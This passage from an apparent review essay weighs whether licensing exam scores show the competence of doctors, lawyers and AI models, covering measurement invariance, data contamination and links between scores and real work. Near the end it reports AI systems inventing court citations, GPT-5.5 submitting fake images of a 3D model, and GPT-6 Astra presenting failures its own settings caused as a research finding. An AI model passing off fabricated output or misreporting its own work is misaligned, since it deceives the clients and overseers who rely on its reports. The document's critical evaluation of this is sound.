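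This shows that supervisors see skills a written exam misses, but it is weaker evidence that they judge those skills well. The supervisors had volunteered, only 32 percent of them answered, and they were reporting on people they had chosen to work with. The article's authors also favour such programmes. They cite a study in which lawyers from New Hampshire's Daniel Webster programme, which replaces the bar exam with two years of practical training and assessment, outperformed lawyers who had passed the exam. But Daniel Webster is an honours programme, so its students may have been stronger to begin with.

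Discipline records won't be able to settle the matter for a long time. At the national discipline rate for 2019, Oregon's 49 new lawyers would produce one case in about eight years, and probably longer because discipline is rare early in a career. IAALS's *Pathways to Legal Licensure* describes a planned evaluation of licensing routes in three states. That evaluation might give earlier answers if it covers the quality of lawyers' work.

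Arizona may offer the cleanest test of what supervision adds. Its pass mark is 270, so someone who scores 269 can qualify through two years of supervised work, while someone who scores 271 can practise without it. Their legal knowledge should be nearly the same, so a later difference in their work would suggest that supervision had mattered. But only about half of those eligible join the programme, and they may differ from those who don't.

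### What exam studies can measure

The studies linking exam scores to patient deaths or discipline follow people who already have a degree, have passed a character review and, in medicine, have trained in a hospital. Scores might predict these outcomes better or worse among people without that background. Supervisors correct weak doctors' mistakes and residency programmes dismiss some of those doctors, so scores might matter more without those checks. But medical knowledge may do patients little good if the doctor can't examine them, so scores might matter less among people who had never trained.

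Removing one stage could help separate these effects, but regulators usually put something else in its place. ECFMG replaced the clinical skills exam with its Pathways, and Oregon's candidates who skip the bar exam must produce a portfolio. Washington lets people become lawyers without law school, but Pampena explains that they must first spend four years as apprentices. None of the studies follows people who entered practice with only an exam pass, so they can't show how safely such people would work.

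## What AI systems score on licensing exams, and whether the scores mean the same thing

Language models now outscore most human candidates on the multiple-choice parts of medical and legal exams. A model has no degree, supervised cases or career at stake to back up its score, so any claim about its competence has to rest on the score alone. Whether the score can support such a claim depends partly on whether it means the same thing for a model as for a person.

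### From a bare pass to a perfect score

In a study by Kung and colleagues (2023), ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, reached the passing threshold on USMLE questions. Nori and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5's successor, GPT-4, beat the threshold by more than 20 points. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) recounts both results and describes a review of 45 studies from 17 countries, in which GPT-4 answered 81 percent of medical exam questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 58 percent. The reviewers still judged GPT-4 unready for unsupervised use.

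Early models did much worse on questions with images. *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT* reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 86.8 percent of 182 text questions from Spain's 2022 medical exam, but only 26.1 percent of 23 questions with images. Guessing among four options would give about 25 percent.

Researchers often test AI systems on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions taken from USMLE material. GPT-4 scored 71 percent on it in tests by Alaa and colleagues. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence, which makes AI tools for doctors, got the first perfect score with its Darwin model in September 2026.

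Once a model scores 100 percent, the test can't show whether a later model is better, a limit called a ceiling effect. A perfect score can also suggest that the model learned the answer key. If any official answer is wrong, the model has to give that wrong answer to score 100 percent, and medical knowledge alone would not lead it to do that. MedQA's questions have been public since 2021, so a model could have learned the key.

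### GPT-4's bar score and the choice of comparison group

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of candidates. Katz and colleagues (2023), who ran the simulation, had scored GPT-4 at 298 out of 400, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for written work. They mostly compared this score with the average candidate's and mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote.

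NCBE publishes no percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the best-known unofficial estimates came from Illinois, where a score of 300 was at about the 90th percentile in February 2019. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July. The median Illinois score, converted to the same scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups.

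| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. Suppose 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below it, including all 30 who fail. Then 32 of the 70 who pass scored below GPT-4, which puts it at the 46th percentile of new lawyers.

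A licence depends on the pass mark, though, and GPT-4's 298 is well above 270, the highest pass mark in any state that uses the exam. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how Katz and colleagues had graded the written answers. GPT-4 would still pass in the strictest state unless its written score fell from 140 to below 112. The doubts about grading matter more for the claim that GPT-4 writes like a lawyer, since only about 15 percent of successful candidates had lower written scores.

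### Bar and engineering results in 2026

In March 2026 Descrybe, a company that sells legal AI, tested its own system and three general-purpose ones on 200 official practice questions for the multiple-choice bar exam. Its paper *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that Descrybe's system answered all 200 correctly, ChatGPT 5.2 answered 187, Gemini 3 Pro 184 and Claude Opus 4.5 177. The company had an interest in the result, and it concedes that any of the systems, including its own, may have seen the questions in training.

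Some questions seem to be hard for models in general. In Descrybe's results, at least two of the three general models were wrong on 11 questions. If the models had made their mistakes independently, this would have happened on about four. The figures therefore suggest that the errors overlap more than Descrybe implies when it describes them as largely non-overlapping.

The general models gave no sign of doubt in 49 of their 52 wrong answers, which is a concern if we expect professionals to know when to ask for help. Models can do better when asked how sure they are. When García-Hidalgo and colleagues asked for certainty ratings from 1 to 100, a randomly chosen correct answer from GPT-5.2 had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 87 to 90 percent of the time.

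Models' scores on written exams still vary widely. *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on 81 cases in German public law. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 out of 100, Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1 and the third-placed model 43.8. A language model graded the essays against a reference solution, so these marks are less certain than multiple-choice scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a study of a Polish exam for members of an appeals board, concludes that human examiners remain indispensable when marks depend on the quality of an argument.

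India's legal exams show a similar contrast. According to *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best human scores on all four multiple-choice exams. But on a written paper about court practice and procedure, all five graders marked the model's answers lower than the human answers. The model averaged 68, and the human answers averaged 82.

Published results for engineering are older. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) cites studies of ChatGPT on the FE exam, including a 2024 study that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. There seem to be no published results for current models on the FE or PE exams.

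The closest recent work, *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), tests models on part of the licensing exam for American nuclear reactor operators, on which human candidates need 80 percent. The paper argues that because the threshold is the same for everyone, the exam can "assess a model against a human on identical terms." The questions and the threshold are identical, but a score of 80 percent could still mean different things for an operator and a model.

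### What measurement invariance requires

Measurement invariance is the condition that a given score means the same thing in two different groups of test takers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains it with a simple model of how someone responds to one item:

response = baseline + weight × ability + noise

An item's baseline reflects how easy it is, and its weight is how strongly the response depends on the ability being tested. Researchers can compare human and model scores directly only if each item has the same baseline and weight in both groups. If only the weights match, they can study differences within each group, but they can't conclude that the group with the higher average has more of the ability.

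An item shows differential item functioning if one group is more likely to get it right than people of equal ability in the other group. Exam makers usually check for this one item at a time, as NCBE did when it compared men and women. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes a common version, which for each item fits

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × ability + c × group

where group is 0 or 1. If c is clearly different from zero, the item is easier for one group than for the other at the same ability. Researchers can repeat the check for any division they have data on. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) does so for gender and earlier mathematical knowledge on a university maths exam.

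Two groups can have the same total score even when different items are hard for them. In this invented example, four items get steadily harder for medical students. The order of difficulty is the same for Model A, which is more able than the students, but reversed for Model B.

| Item | Students' chance of success | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 98% | 73% |
| 2 | 73% | 95% | 88% |
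| 3 | 50% | 88% | 95% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% | 98% |
| Average | 60% | 89% | 89% |

Model A's chances of answering each item correctly are those the Rasch model gives after adding two units to the students' ability, so invariance holds for Model A. An examiner can assume that Model A, like a strong student, knows the basic material in item 1. That assumption would be wrong for Model B, which has the same total score but fails item 1 more than a quarter of the time.

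Because the check measures an item's difficulty relative to other items, it would miss a model that had memorised every question on an exam equally well. No item would stand out, and the model would appear very able.

An item's relative difficulty can change a lot even when all the test takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared how hard the same benchmark items were for models in English and in other languages. Difficulty differed significantly for 48 percent of items in a set of school maths problems and 32 percent in a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Across both sets, the average shift changed a model's chance of answering correctly by about 22 percentage points. If translation can change difficulty this much, researchers can't assume that an item's difficulty relative to the others is the same for people and models.

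### Spain's January 2026 exams

García-Hidalgo and colleagues compared humans and models on four Spanish exams, for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. These exams rank candidates for specialty training rather than license them to practise. *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance* reports that 13,711 people sat the medical exam in January 2025 for 9,007 places, and that the exam counted for 90 percent of their ranking.

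Every question has four options. A correct answer earns three points and a wrong one loses a point, so a blind guess gains nothing on average. Human candidates can leave questions blank, but the models never did.

The study tested 12 model configurations on 839 valid exam questions from January 2026. Six configurations used GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, and the other six used Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each Claude model and each GPT-5.2 effort level took the exams once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt asking for expert answers. GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt scored highest, answering 795 questions correctly (94.8 percent), and Claude Haiku 4.5 with the neutral prompt scored lowest, at 85.2 percent.

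| Exam | Questions | Average candidate | Best configuration | Correlation between human and model results by question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 65.3% | 99.5% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 220 | 55.9% | 90.9% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 210 | Not available | 92.9% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 61.3% | 98.1% | 0.38 |

The nursing score partly reflects how the researchers gave the test. Twenty nursing questions and 14 pharmacy questions had images, which the models did not receive. The model configurations still answered correctly 71 percent of the time on the 24 of these questions with usable data from human candidates, so many of the questions could be answered without the image. In medicine, where the models did receive the images, they answered 90 percent of the image questions correctly.

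To compare difficulty, the researchers ranked the questions by the share of candidates who answered correctly, and again by the share of the 12 configurations that did. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.45.

The ceiling on the models' scores does not seem to explain by itself why the correlation was only 0.40. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so differences in difficulty among those questions could not contribute to the correlation. García-Hidalgo and colleagues allowed for this ceiling when they simulated what would happen if humans and models found the same questions hard. They set each question's difficulty from the human results and gave every model the same extra ability on every question, enough to match the models' actual average.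 The simulated correlation averaged 0.63, and none of the 2,000 simulations gave one as low as 0.40.

The models did unexpectedly well on many questions that people found hard. All 12 configurations correctly answered 147 questions that fewer than half of the candidates got right. The simulation had predicted about 51 such questions.

The models' mistakes looked much like people's. When the models were wrong, they chose the most common wrong answer among human candidates 64 percent of the time. The expected figure was 65 percent if they had picked wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates.

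The study is good evidence against the idea that a model simply has more of the same ability as a human candidate, spread evenly over every question. It is weaker evidence that invariance fails, because the researchers had only totals for each question, not individual candidates' answers, and so couldn't compare people and models of equal ability. They also point out that the simulation rules out only one version of a shared ability, in which the models have a uniform advantage.

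Another problem is that the 12 configurations are only four models with different settings, and a model tends to repeat its mistakes when someone rewords the prompt. Simulations of this kind normally treat answers as independent once ability and difficulty are fixed. If four people each sat an exam three times, their results would also match a national ranking of difficulty less closely than those of 12 different people. Some of the gap between 0.40 and 0.63 may therefore come from having so few models. Comparing two groups of people, such as candidates who trained in Spain and candidates who trained abroad, would show how much disagreement about difficulty is normal.

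Other research on medical questions also finds a loose match between which questions are hard for models and which are hard for people. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) measured difficulty for a model using the probability it gives to the correct option, which varies even when the model gets everything right. On USMLE questions, the best such measures correlated at about 0.33 with human difficulty.

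Models are worse at judging which questions students will find hard. On 667 USMLE questions, difficulty ratings from three older OpenAI models correlated at only 0.05 to 0.19 with the questions' actual difficulty, according to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025). *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes a Brazilian study in which ten models consistently underestimated how hard 1,031 exam questions were.

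How hard people will find a question is difficult to predict by any method, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that models process questions in an unusual way. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) cites a study of 12,038 USMLE questions in which a statistical model using many features of the text predicted difficulty with a correlation of only 0.32. Difficulty may also depend on factors outside the text, such as how recently students covered a topic.

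Stronger models have come out since the Spanish study, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They would probably make fewer mistakes on these exams, leaving fewer questions on which to compare models with people. On some tests, the top models' scores are also close together without being near 100 percent. On Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), which ranks models on legal reasoning tasks, the top 11 models were within 1.7 percentage points of each other in October 2026, and the leader scored 88.6 percent.

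### Why a model might score so highly

A high score could come from having seen the questions, from cues in the answer options, from broad recall of medicine or law, or from the professional skill the exam is meant to test.

Researchers often reuse exams, which raises the risk that the questions were in a model's training data and that the model memorised them. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 percent of the benchmarks they reviewed took material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. García-Hidalgo and colleagues mention studies that reported leakage as high as 92 percent and lower scores when researchers rewrote the questions.

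The best way to rule out memorisation is to use an exam written after the model was finished. GPT-5.2 and the three Claude 4.5 models came out between September and December 2025, and candidates sat the Spanish exams in January 2026. Unless the examiners reused old questions, the models cannot have memorised them word for word, yet the best configuration still scored 94.8 percent. García-Hidalgo and colleagues are more cautious because the models may have seen similar questions, which is a fair concern, though human candidates also practise on past papers.

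*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a Japanese study, compared how Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, scored on old and new versions of the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam. The model averaged 83.4 points out of 175 on the 2019 to 2023 exams, which had been public for years, and 88 on the 2026 exam, released in the middle of that year. The 2026 pass mark was 99, and human candidates averaged 118.

If the model had memorised the old papers, it should have done worse on the new one. But the comparison is rough, because the same system's score can vary by 10 to 16 points between runs. The 2026 paper may also have been easier, which could hide a drop, since its pass mark was higher than in the previous two years (93 and 81).

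The Japanese result also shows that AI systems don't score well on every licensing exam. The first system reported to pass that part of the exam in its original format did so only in January 2026, after special training, according to *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026).

A model could also exploit cues in the answer options, even on a new exam. For instance, exam writers tend to make the correct option longer because they add details to make it strictly true. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gave the right answer 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. A program that also used features such as position and absolute words like "always" did no better.

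Cues like these can't explain a score of 95 percent. The models correctly answered 93.2 percent of the questions that the program could solve and 91.7 percent of the rest, and this small difference disappeared after adjusting for how hard the questions were for people. Subtler cues may remain, since earlier studies found that models could beat chance when given only the answer options.

Changing the options is another way to test for cues. When Alaa and colleagues added more answer choices to MedQA questions, every model they tested did worse, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. Some decline is inevitable, because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers and guesses the rest would score 70 percent with four options and 64 percent with ten. Only a larger drop would suggest that the model had been relying on the options for more than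 guessing.

Recall is harder to separate from skill, because examiners want candidates to know things. Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because it stored so much text during training. One way to test for skill beyond recall is to write cases in which the usual answer is wrong. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite one study in which doctors solved such cases and models did not, and another in which models had trouble recognising questions that had no answer. Models have improved since then, so current ones may do better.

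In the Spanish study, a model also classified the explanations that GPT-5.2 gave for 238 correct answers. It labelled 59 percent of them as recall and 35 percent as clinical reasoning. On the medical exam, the share labelled as clinical reasoning was higher, at 62 percent. No clinician checked these labels, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer.

The most direct test of skill is to have the model apply the rules to new facts without any options to choose from, as the German law essays do. In checks on the grading, an expert's solution to a different case scored zero, as did an answer that only repeated the facts, so a model could not earn marks with fluent legal prose alone. Claude Opus 5's score of 76.4 suggests some skill in applying law, unless similar solutions were in its training data. Thirty of the other models scored below 44, which suggests that this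 skill is much less common than success on multiple-choice exams.

### Whether AI needs its own evidence

Exam writers rely, without having to think about it, on what they know about people. This supports the view of Alaa and colleagues that an exam needs fresh validation before anyone uses it to judge AI. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths contest that bans calculators and therefore uses convenient numbers. A person who solves its problems could handle awkward numbers with a calculator, but a language model that solves them may fail when the numbers get larger.

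Alaa and colleagues want researchers to validate a benchmark before they rank models on it. Hospitals could check a set of questions against their own records and publish only the results, so patient data would stay in the hospital. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* goes further and calls for new tests designed for AI. These tests could avoid assumptions that hold only for people, but they would also need validating, and at first there would be no evidence of what their scores predict.

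The best reply is that a human pass is also only indirect evidence of competence, since doctors' exam scores explain little of the difference in their patients' death rates. It would therefore be inconsistent to dismiss only the AI system's score for not proving competence in practice. But researchers have measured the link between scores and practice in people, weak as it is, and that measurement doesn't apply to models.

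A high score does rule out one serious failing, ignorance of the material. A system that correctly answers 95 percent of new questions across a whole syllabus must know most of what they cover, whether or not it can use that knowledge with a patient. Ruling out ignorance is close to the purpose Kane gives for licensing exams, to catch people who lack something necessary.

If invariance fails, a model with a high score could still lack something that nearly every human candidate knows, like Model B in the example. In the Spanish data, each question that at least 80 percent of candidates got right was also answered correctly by at least half of the configurations. This means that the models had no glaring gaps in what the exams covered. It doesn't show that people and models find the same things hard, because the simulation predicted the same result.

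The score can't reveal gaps in abilities that examiners take for granted in people, such as remembering what a patient said ten minutes ago.

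## Whether AI exam scores predict how AI performs in real work

Researchers have checked doctors' and lawyers' exam scores against their later work, and they can do the same for AI. A hospital choosing between two AI products wants to know whether the one with the higher exam score will work better for its patients. A regulator deciding whether to allow them wants to know whether a product that passes the exam does acceptable work. An exam can answer one of these questions without answering the other. For example, it could rank products perfectly even if the best of them were unsafe.

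### Exam questions and hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues found that 60 of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested them on benchmarks made from medical exams. To check whether such scores predict performance on real cases, they took MedQA questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each one to ten patients at a large academic hospital whose doctors had written that drug or diagnosis in their notes. They then compared how well models from about 2023 and 2024 did on the questions and on the matching cases.

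| Model | MedQA | All hospital cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

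Alaa and colleagues report the first three columns of figures. The last column is an estimate calculated from those three, assuming the overall hospital figure covers the same matched cases.

Alaa and colleagues describe the relationship between the two scores as modest, but across these seven models the correlation is about −0.06. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, which lowered its score there. Without GPT-4, the correlation is 0.18. Both estimates are imprecise because they come from so few models. The 95 percent confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.78 to 0.72, which includes both strong negative and strong positive correlations. Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 models for a correlation of 0.3.

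Individual questions were more informative than total scores. Alaa and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on cases matched to questions it got right with its accuracy on all cases. They saw little improvement and concluded that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict success with similar patients. But the average for all cases includes the cases matched to correct answers, which shrinks the difference. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was about 45 percent on cases matched to questions the model had answered correctly and 23 percent on the others. A correct answer therefore helped predict success for most of these models, but hardly at all for GPT-4.

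Even so, 45 percent is a poor result on cases that supposedly require knowledge the model has just shown. The hospital notes had no answer options and contained far more medical detail, much of it irrelevant to the decision. The matching may also explain part of the low score, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge. Two patients can receive the same drug for different reasons, so a question about one may not test what a doctor needed to know about the other.

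### Rankings of newer models

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 19 medical benchmarks with checkable answers, including MedQA and other multiple-choice sets. They then gave 12 of the models open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions and reasoning towards a diagnosis. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the checkable tasks but eighth on the open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 ranked fifth on the checkable tasks and first on the open-ended ones.

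Eight of the 12 models with the best results on checkable tasks also have results on the open-ended ones. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.14 among those eight, and 0.24 when two weaker models with published results on both are added. Range restriction is a likely reason the correlations are so low, because the best models' checkable scores are so close together. The same problem affects studies of lawyers. Warner and colleagues could get a much better estimate by testing all 61 models on the open-ended tasks.

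The open-ended tasks are also an imperfect measure of performance in practice. Most consist of a single question and answer, and language models graded the answers. GPT-5 mini was one of the graders on nearly all tasks, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 took the top two places, so the graders may have favoured answers written in a familiar style.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to clinical practice. Doctors wrote its 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels. The first level has 319 multiple-choice questions on clinical guidelines. The second has 852 short cases that state the clinical question and the facts needed to answer it. The third has 365 real laboratory reports with little background, and the model has to identify the problem itself.

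| Level | Lowest of ten models | Highest of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline questions | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| Short cases | 29.2% | 65.8% |
| Laboratory reports | 18.2% | 44.7% |

The guideline scores can't predict how the models perform on the other two levels, because those scores hardly differ between models. The best model answered 318 questions correctly and the worst 311. If ten models all had the same small chance of getting each question wrong, a gap of six or seven correct answers between the best and the worst would be normal. Zhao and colleagues calculate negative correlations between guideline scores and scores on the other levels, but rightly call them uninformative.

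The models' rankings differed even between the two harder levels (correlation 0.19, confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73). OpenEvidence, whose maker had announced the first perfect MedQA score two months earlier, came seventh on the short cases and first on the laboratory reports. However, the researchers tested OpenEvidence through its public website and the other models under fixed conditions.

Exam scores would probably predict practice better across a wider range of models. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares models' scores across 38 medical specialties. Scores in cardiology, infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine correlated at more than 0.9, although pathology and radiation oncology were less closely related to the rest. These high correlations don't prove that the specialties require the same skill, because they may mostly reflect the models' size, the problem Kearns found with other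 benchmarks.

### Where the points are lost

Exam questions give candidates information they would otherwise have to work out, which may explain much of the drop between levels. In one of Zhao and colleagues' laboratory cases, the patient has fatty liver disease. A multiple-choice question could ask what a given value of FIB-4, an index of liver scarring, implies. Given only the laboratory report, the model has to identify scarring as the issue, calculate the index, apply the right threshold and recommend what to do next.

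Zhao and colleagues scored each of these stages separately. On average, the models earned 77 percent of the points for picking out the relevant information, 39 percent for calculations, 37 percent for applying evidence to the patient and 16 percent for recommendations. They avoided 95.5 percent of the penalty points for dangerous errors, which the doctors had listed in advance.

The marking scheme may explain some of the low scores. The models earned only 17 percent of the points for finding the right evidence, but an answer had to name a supporting source to get those points, and a good doctor advising a colleague often wouldn't name one. Two of the models also scored higher when the researchers asked them for longer answers. A score of 45 percent therefore doesn't mean that more than half of the advice was wrong. The automated grader seems to have applied the scheme well, since it agreed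 with the majority of three doctors on 94.5 percent of the judgments they checked.

Multiple-choice scores can mislead even when the task stays the same. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) added more than 15,000 questions to an existing benchmark and restructured the questions in four ways to make guessing and answer biases less useful. They found little evidence that models had seen the questions before, but still concluded that standard scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

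### The same model with different users

A model that answers well on its own may not help the person using it. The clearest evidence is a trial led by Andrew Bean at Oxford, reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

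When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. Neither result was better than the control group's. Participants often left out important symptoms and sometimes did not use a correct suggestion from the model. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients had predicted these failures.

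Stronger models have come out since 2024, and they may be better at asking for missing details. But more medical knowledge alone could not have helped much, because the earlier models named a relevant condition nearly every time they had the full description. An exam question always supplies that description, so getting better at drawing it out of a worried patient would not raise a model's exam score.

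Doctors have benefited more than the public from using AI. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 92 doctors worked through written cases about how to manage patients. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only conventional resources. An earlier trial by some of the same researchers, on diagnosis, had found almost no benefit, with median scores of 76 percent for doctors using GPT-4 and 74 percent for the others. GPT-4 on its own scored well above both groups, so the doctors who had access to it made little use of a good source of advice.

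OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI in the care of real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible errors, but the clinicians made the final decisions. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups.

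GPT-4o thus helped clinicians in Nairobi but not the British public, although its medical knowledge was the same in both cases. The Nairobi clinicians could describe a patient properly and recognise a sensible warning, and the software gave warnings without being asked. A study of doctors can treat an exam score as a measure of the person who will do the work, but an AI model's score describes only one part of a system that also includes the software and the user.

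### Invented citations in court

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The case is a well-documented example of AI failing at professional work, but it doesn't show that a model with a passing bar score invents cases. The lawyers filed the brief on March 1, 2023, two weeks before the release of GPT-4, whose bar exam result people often mention alongside the case.

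Later cases involve stronger tools. In May 2025, a retired judge overseeing disputes in *Lacey v. State Farm* ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. Their brief relied on an outline that a lawyer had produced with several AI products, including Google Gemini and tools made for legal research. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited decisions did not exist.

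The bar exam would not have caught this problem, because candidates don't have to find real cases and cite them accurately. The multiple-choice section gives them statements of law to choose from, and the performance tasks supply the legal materials. Examiners also have little reason to test whether candidates make up court decisions, since few lawyers would do so by accident.

Sanctions show that a kind of error exists, but not how common it is. Nobody counts the briefs that lawyers prepare with AI and file without trouble, and courts miss some errors. The number of sanctions could rise even while models become more accurate, because more lawyers use them. Each sanction also involves two failures, the model's error and the lawyer's failure to check the brief before signing it.

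### Paid freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete jobs that clients pay for. An agent here is a model with software that lets it use a computer and work through a task by itself. The index has 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. Most come from freelancers who sold the researchers the instructions, input files and finished work from a past job. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

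Three human evaluators compared each AI result with the freelancer's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. They agreed about 94 percent of the time. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

| Date | Best result | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.1%; GPT-5, 1.7% |
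| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 16.1% | Claude Opus 4.8, 8.3%; GPT-5.5, 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 41.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 21% each |

The July figures come from 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report, and the November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best result rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year.

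GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in March 2023, two and a half years before the index came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered at least 85 percent of the questions correctly on Spain's January 2026 health exams, but completed about one in 50 freelance projects.

This gap shows that a model can have a professional's knowledge without being able to finish a long job. In the first round, evaluators found that 36 percent of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 18 percent included corrupted files. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Licensing exams don't test whether someone checks that a file works before sending it, because anyone who has got through medical school can be expected to do that. The gap does not show that medical exams fail to predict medical work, since most of the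 projects have nothing to do with medicine or law, and a good doctor would also fail at 3D animation.

A candidate can also pass many exams with a third of the answers wrong, but a client may reject a whole project over one serious fault. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, and an agent meets each of them 83 percent of the time, independently of the others. It would meet all 20 in only 2.4 percent of projects, while an agent that meets each requirement 96 percent of the time would do so in 44 percent. Real requirements aren't independent or equally important, but the example shows how a moderate gain in reliability can produce a much larger rise in finished work. It also suggests why the rise was so hard to predict from exam scores, since a model that improved from 83 to 96 percent on an exam would have passed both times.

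Part of the improvement came from the software around the models. By July 2026, according to 新智元, a second agent was inspecting the work as a demanding client would and sending it back for correction. Agents also had 24 hours and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. An exam score for the model alone would not measure any gain from these changes.

AI was also an unreliable judge of such work in the July round. Automated graders overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times, though they ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which an evaluator could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. Benchmarks that use AI graders may therefore rank systems fairly well but mislead readers about whether any of them is good enough.

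Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set a stricter test by giving models its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It marked the results against what it expects of an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

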